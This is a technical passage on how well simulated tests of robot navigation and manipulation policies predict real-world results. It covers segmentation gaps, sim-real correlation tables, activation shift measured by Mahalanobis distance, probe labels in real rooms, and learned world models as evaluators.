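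The 77% version did even worse on the robot. The researchers scanned one of the homes to build a digital copy. This version succeeded in 8 of 10 rollouts in the copy but never in the home itself. A digital copy of a home is evidently not enough to predict what a network will do in the real one.

Gervet and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and the real world to differences in the images. They tested segmentation models, which outline and name the objects in an image, and scored them from 0 to 1. An object counted as found when the predicted and true outlines had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. A model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. A model trained on real images scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones.

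The systems also failed for different reasons in simulation and in real homes. For the system with learned exploration, segmentation errors caused over half of the failures in simulation and none in the homes. The simulator had supplied perfect depth, but five of the system's six failures in the homes came from depth sensor errors, such as those caused by reflections in mirrors and televisions.

The end-to-end network often detected its target in the real homes but didn't stop near it. A probe for target visibility might well have worked on that robot even though the policy failed.

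Gervet and colleagues report correlations of 0.20 and 0.30 between simulated and real outcomes on matched rollouts for two versions that never succeeded in the real home. But a correlation is undefined when one of the two quantities never varies. The figures equal the share of rollouts that ended the same way in both settings, which may be what the researchers calculated.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

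More recent work tests whether a simulator at least ranks policies correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five VLAs, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on nine tabletop tasks in three simulated benchmarks and on a physical arm. The researchers varied the tasks in four ways and ran 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates.

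| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, contrast and lighting | 0.241 | 0.701 | 0.672 |
| Object layout | 0.858 | 0.420 | 0.865 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.722 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.814 | not tested | 0.882 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |

When the wording changed, VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as tests on real robots did. When the images changed, it ranked the model that did best on real robots fourth and the one that did worst second. Both VLA-Arena and LIBERO run on MuJoCo, but that alone doesn't mean LIBERO's scores are equally unreliable for changed images.

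With only five models, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Each model also had only five real rollouts per task and change, or about 45 per change across all tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

The study's other measure, which change harmed each model most, is more useful for interpretability. On the physical arm, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by layout changes. REALM gave the same order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes did far more harm than unfamiliar objects. A researcher who used VLA-Arena to decide which failure to investigate would probably start with how the network encodes positions, even though unfamiliar objects are the bigger problem on the real robot.

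Training a model further in the simulator also affects the comparison. With 10 REALM demonstrations per task, the average correlation rose from 0.785 to 0.878. With 20, the pattern of failures matched the real one less well than with no extra training, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The LIBERO models in most probing studies could overfit in the same way, since LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task. However, the safe number may differ between simulators.

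Other checks are narrower. *WorldComposer* (2026) tests policies in "digital cousins", simulated scenes that resemble real ones without copying them, and reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results over three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) rebuilds simulated scenes from videos of robots, and compares simulation with the real world on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two models succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both.

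Individual rollouts are harder to predict than averages, because a difference of a few millimetres can change whether a grasp succeeds. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore averages 20 simulated rollouts for each real one, with starting positions drawn from a 2-centimetre square around the real position. The same method would suit an intervention experiment that compares a steered robot with its simulated counterpart.

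### How far real images move the activations

Even if a policy works on a robot, a probe from the simulator may receive activations unlike any it was trained on. One way to measure the shift is the Mahalanobis distance. If simulated images give activations with mean μ and covariance Σ, the distance of a real image's activations *h* is

*D* = √[(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)]

which counts a shift as large if it is large compared with the usual variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a real image shifts each by 0.5. That is half a standard deviation for the first and five for the second, so *D* is √(0.25 + 25), or about 5.

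*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this distance to compare image encoders for a navigation robot, and concludes that an encoder pretrained on a large synthetic dataset with added noise generalises better because its features for synthetic images cover those for real ones.

A small distance would be reassuring, but a large one doesn't mean the probe will fail. A linear probe's output changes by *w* · δ, where *w* is the probe's weight vector and δ is the shift in activations, so only the part of the shift along *w* affects the output. In the example, a probe that uses only the first activation, with a weight of 1, is off by 0.5 no matter how much the second activation shifts.

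*VLaRL* (2026) tries to correct the shift. Its researchers train a small additional controller in simulation, on top of a frozen VLA. They note that a VLA's internal representations may differ between simulated and real images, so during training they map the simulated activations towards the real ones. A probe could be trained the same way, using exact simulator labels on activations that resemble the real robot's.

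Matching only the overall distributions of simulated and real activations could still mix up concepts. If the bowl is on the left in 80% of the simulated frames and 20% of the real ones, the mapping might send "left" to "right". Researchers would still need to test the probe against labels from the real room.

### The Naver Labs study of a physical robot

Janny, Poirier and colleagues ran such a test in *Reasoning in Visual Navigation of End-to-end Trained Agents* (CVPR 2025), a study from Naver Labs. They trained navigation agents in simulation and recorded 262 episodes with a fast-moving robot in a real building.

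For a fast robot, the simulator's physics matters as well as its visual appearance. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another 30 cm if it responds 0.3 seconds late, and an agent that has only practised instant stops has had no reason to learn to allow for the delay.

An earlier Naver Labs study by Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2022) obtained competitive PointNav results on a real robot without any special adaptation. They first trained the agent on a variety of tasks, then trained it further in a simulated version of the building. This suggests that the collapse Gervet and colleagues saw may not be general to end-to-end networks, but the ObjectNav task Gervet and colleagues used also required the network to recognise objects.

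Janny and colleagues trained probes to predict their agent's pose from its hidden state, using labels from the simulator, and tested the probes in the simulator too. They report that the agent had learned realistic dynamics for open-loop forecasting, which means predicting its movement without new sensor readings, and they studied how these forecasts interact with sensing. Strictly, the pose probes describe the network in simulation. Even if the agent navigated well on a real robot, that wouldn't show that the probe result holds there.

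They tested the second kind with occupancy, meaning which parts of the floor are blocked. They trained an occupancy probe in the simulator, then ran the probe on hidden states from the physical robot. The reference labels came from a map of the building and the robot's estimate of its pose.

These labels are less exact than a simulator's. If the estimated heading is wrong by 3°, a point 3 metres ahead lands 16 cm to one side on the map, which is enough to label a doorway as a wall. The map also doesn't show the new position of a chair that someone moved after the survey. Some of the probe's apparent errors on the robot are therefore errors in the labels.

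Janny and colleagues also found evidence that the agent's memory contains fairly precise plans over a limited horizon. They found a link between longer-term planning and the agent's value function, which estimates future reward. The 262 episodes cover several experiments, so each result from the physical robot is based on fewer episodes.

There is less evidence for the third kind of transfer. Häon and colleagues steered a UR5 arm using directions labelled with words from the model's vocabulary. Jin and colleagues changed how closely a physical arm approached coloured chips, using features learned from that robot's own rollouts. Neither experiment tested whether a direction found with simulator labels works unchanged on a real robot. Safety is one obstacle to such a test. Jin and colleagues used only a narrow range of strengths on the physical arm because stronger edits had made the simulated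 robot collapse.

### Labels for a room without a simulator

In a real room, researchers have to measure what a simulator would have recorded. They have four main substitutes.

| Substitute | What it provides | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | Poses of objects that carry markers | Works only in the equipped room; the robot may see the markers |
| Mapped room | Free floor, distance to fixed objects | Goes out of date when furniture moves |
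| Segmentation and depth models | Object outlines and distances in any image | Makes errors that vary with the scene |
| Digital copy of the room | Every label that a simulator offers | Needs an accurate robot pose and an unchanged room |

Motion capture uses several fixed cameras to locate reflective markers, and it provides the closest equivalent to a simulator's poses. But if only the bowl has markers, a probe may learn to detect the markers rather than the bowl. Putting markers on every object would prevent this.

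Gervet and colleagues say scanning and digitising one house takes a few hours. They also had to discard camera depths beyond 4 metres because they were unreliable, which leaves gaps in any depth labels taken directly from the sensor.

Some concepts can be labeled on a real robot without measuring anything. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for two labels, the object named in the instruction and the scene the robot is in. The real-world set has six scenes with six possible targets each, and within a scene the objects and the robot always start in the same positions. The researchers know both labels exactly because they arranged the scene and wrote the instruction. This only works for facts the experimenter controls, so something like the distance to the bowl during a grasp still has to be measured.

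For automatic labels, the error rate has to come from a hand-checked sample of the same footage. Suppose a probe gives the true answer in a share *a* of frames, and the label is wrong in a share *e*. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probe matches a yes-or-no label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *a* = 0.95 and an assumed *e* of 0.10, the measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. The probe appears to lose 9 points on the real robot, although its actual accuracy has not changed.

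A researcher who knows *e* can reverse the calculation:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

But the correction depends heavily on *e*. If someone checks 200 frames by hand and finds 20 wrong labels, the true error rate could plausibly be between 6% and 14%, so the corrected accuracy could be between 91% and 100%.

Labelling errors distort results more for rare concepts. Suppose the target is in view in 5% of frames, and the labelling model misses 20% of those frames and wrongly marks 2% of the others. Of every 1,000 frames, it marks 59 as positive, and 19 of those are wrong. Scored against these labels, a perfect probe would have an accuracy of 97.1% but a balanced accuracy of only 83%.

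Errors that the probe and the labels share are worse, because they raise the score. A segmentation model may mark a reflection in a mirror as a chair, and the robot's network may make the same mistake. If this happens in 10% of frames and the probe is right in the rest, the probe will score 100% when its true accuracy is 90%. A laser scan of the room doesn't help much, since mirrors cause errors in laser scans too, so someone has to check the frames by eye.

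### Worlds without a list of objects

A learned world model is a network that generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the robot's action. It can replace a simulator without anyone having to model objects. *RoboWorld* (2026) starts from the first image of a real test, lets the policy choose an action, generates the next image, and repeats. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests. The comparison took 100 hours of computation on H100 graphics processors.

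The loop produces only images and actions, so a program has no statement such as on(bowl, plate) to check. LIBERO's software detects when the task is complete, but the RoboWorld researchers used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to score the outcomes. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot in a world model, uses both human and automated labels for the outcomes and measures how well the two agree. A probe for the distance between gripper and mug would similarly need a depth or segmentation model run on generated images, and the model's error rate on those images may differ from its rate on photographs.

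Objects that leave the camera's view are a harder problem. In AI2-THOR, a bowl behind a wall still has a position, so researchers can test whether an agent remembers it. A world model only has to produce a plausible image when the camera turns back, and the bowl might reappear somewhere else or not at all. If a probe were trained to predict where the bowl is while it's out of view, there would be no true position to check its predictions against. Researchers could look for the bowl's position in the world model's own activations, but they would need labels to check that probe too.

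As with distance probes, a high correlation can hide a constant error, such as a world model that scores every policy 20 points too low, so *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* also calculates the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks and accepts some remaining bias, arguing that a policy that performs much better than another in the world model will probably also perform better on the robot. The 20 starting layouts per task came from the world model's own training distribution, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar layouts.

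An engine-based simulator that tracks real results reasonably well is still more practical for a probing study. REALM runs on the simulator Isaac Sim, so a researcher can look up each object's pose. Its average correlation of 0.785 is lower than RoboWorld's 0.989, but the two studies used different policies and tasks, and RoboWorld's figure doesn't separate changes in layout, wording or lighting.
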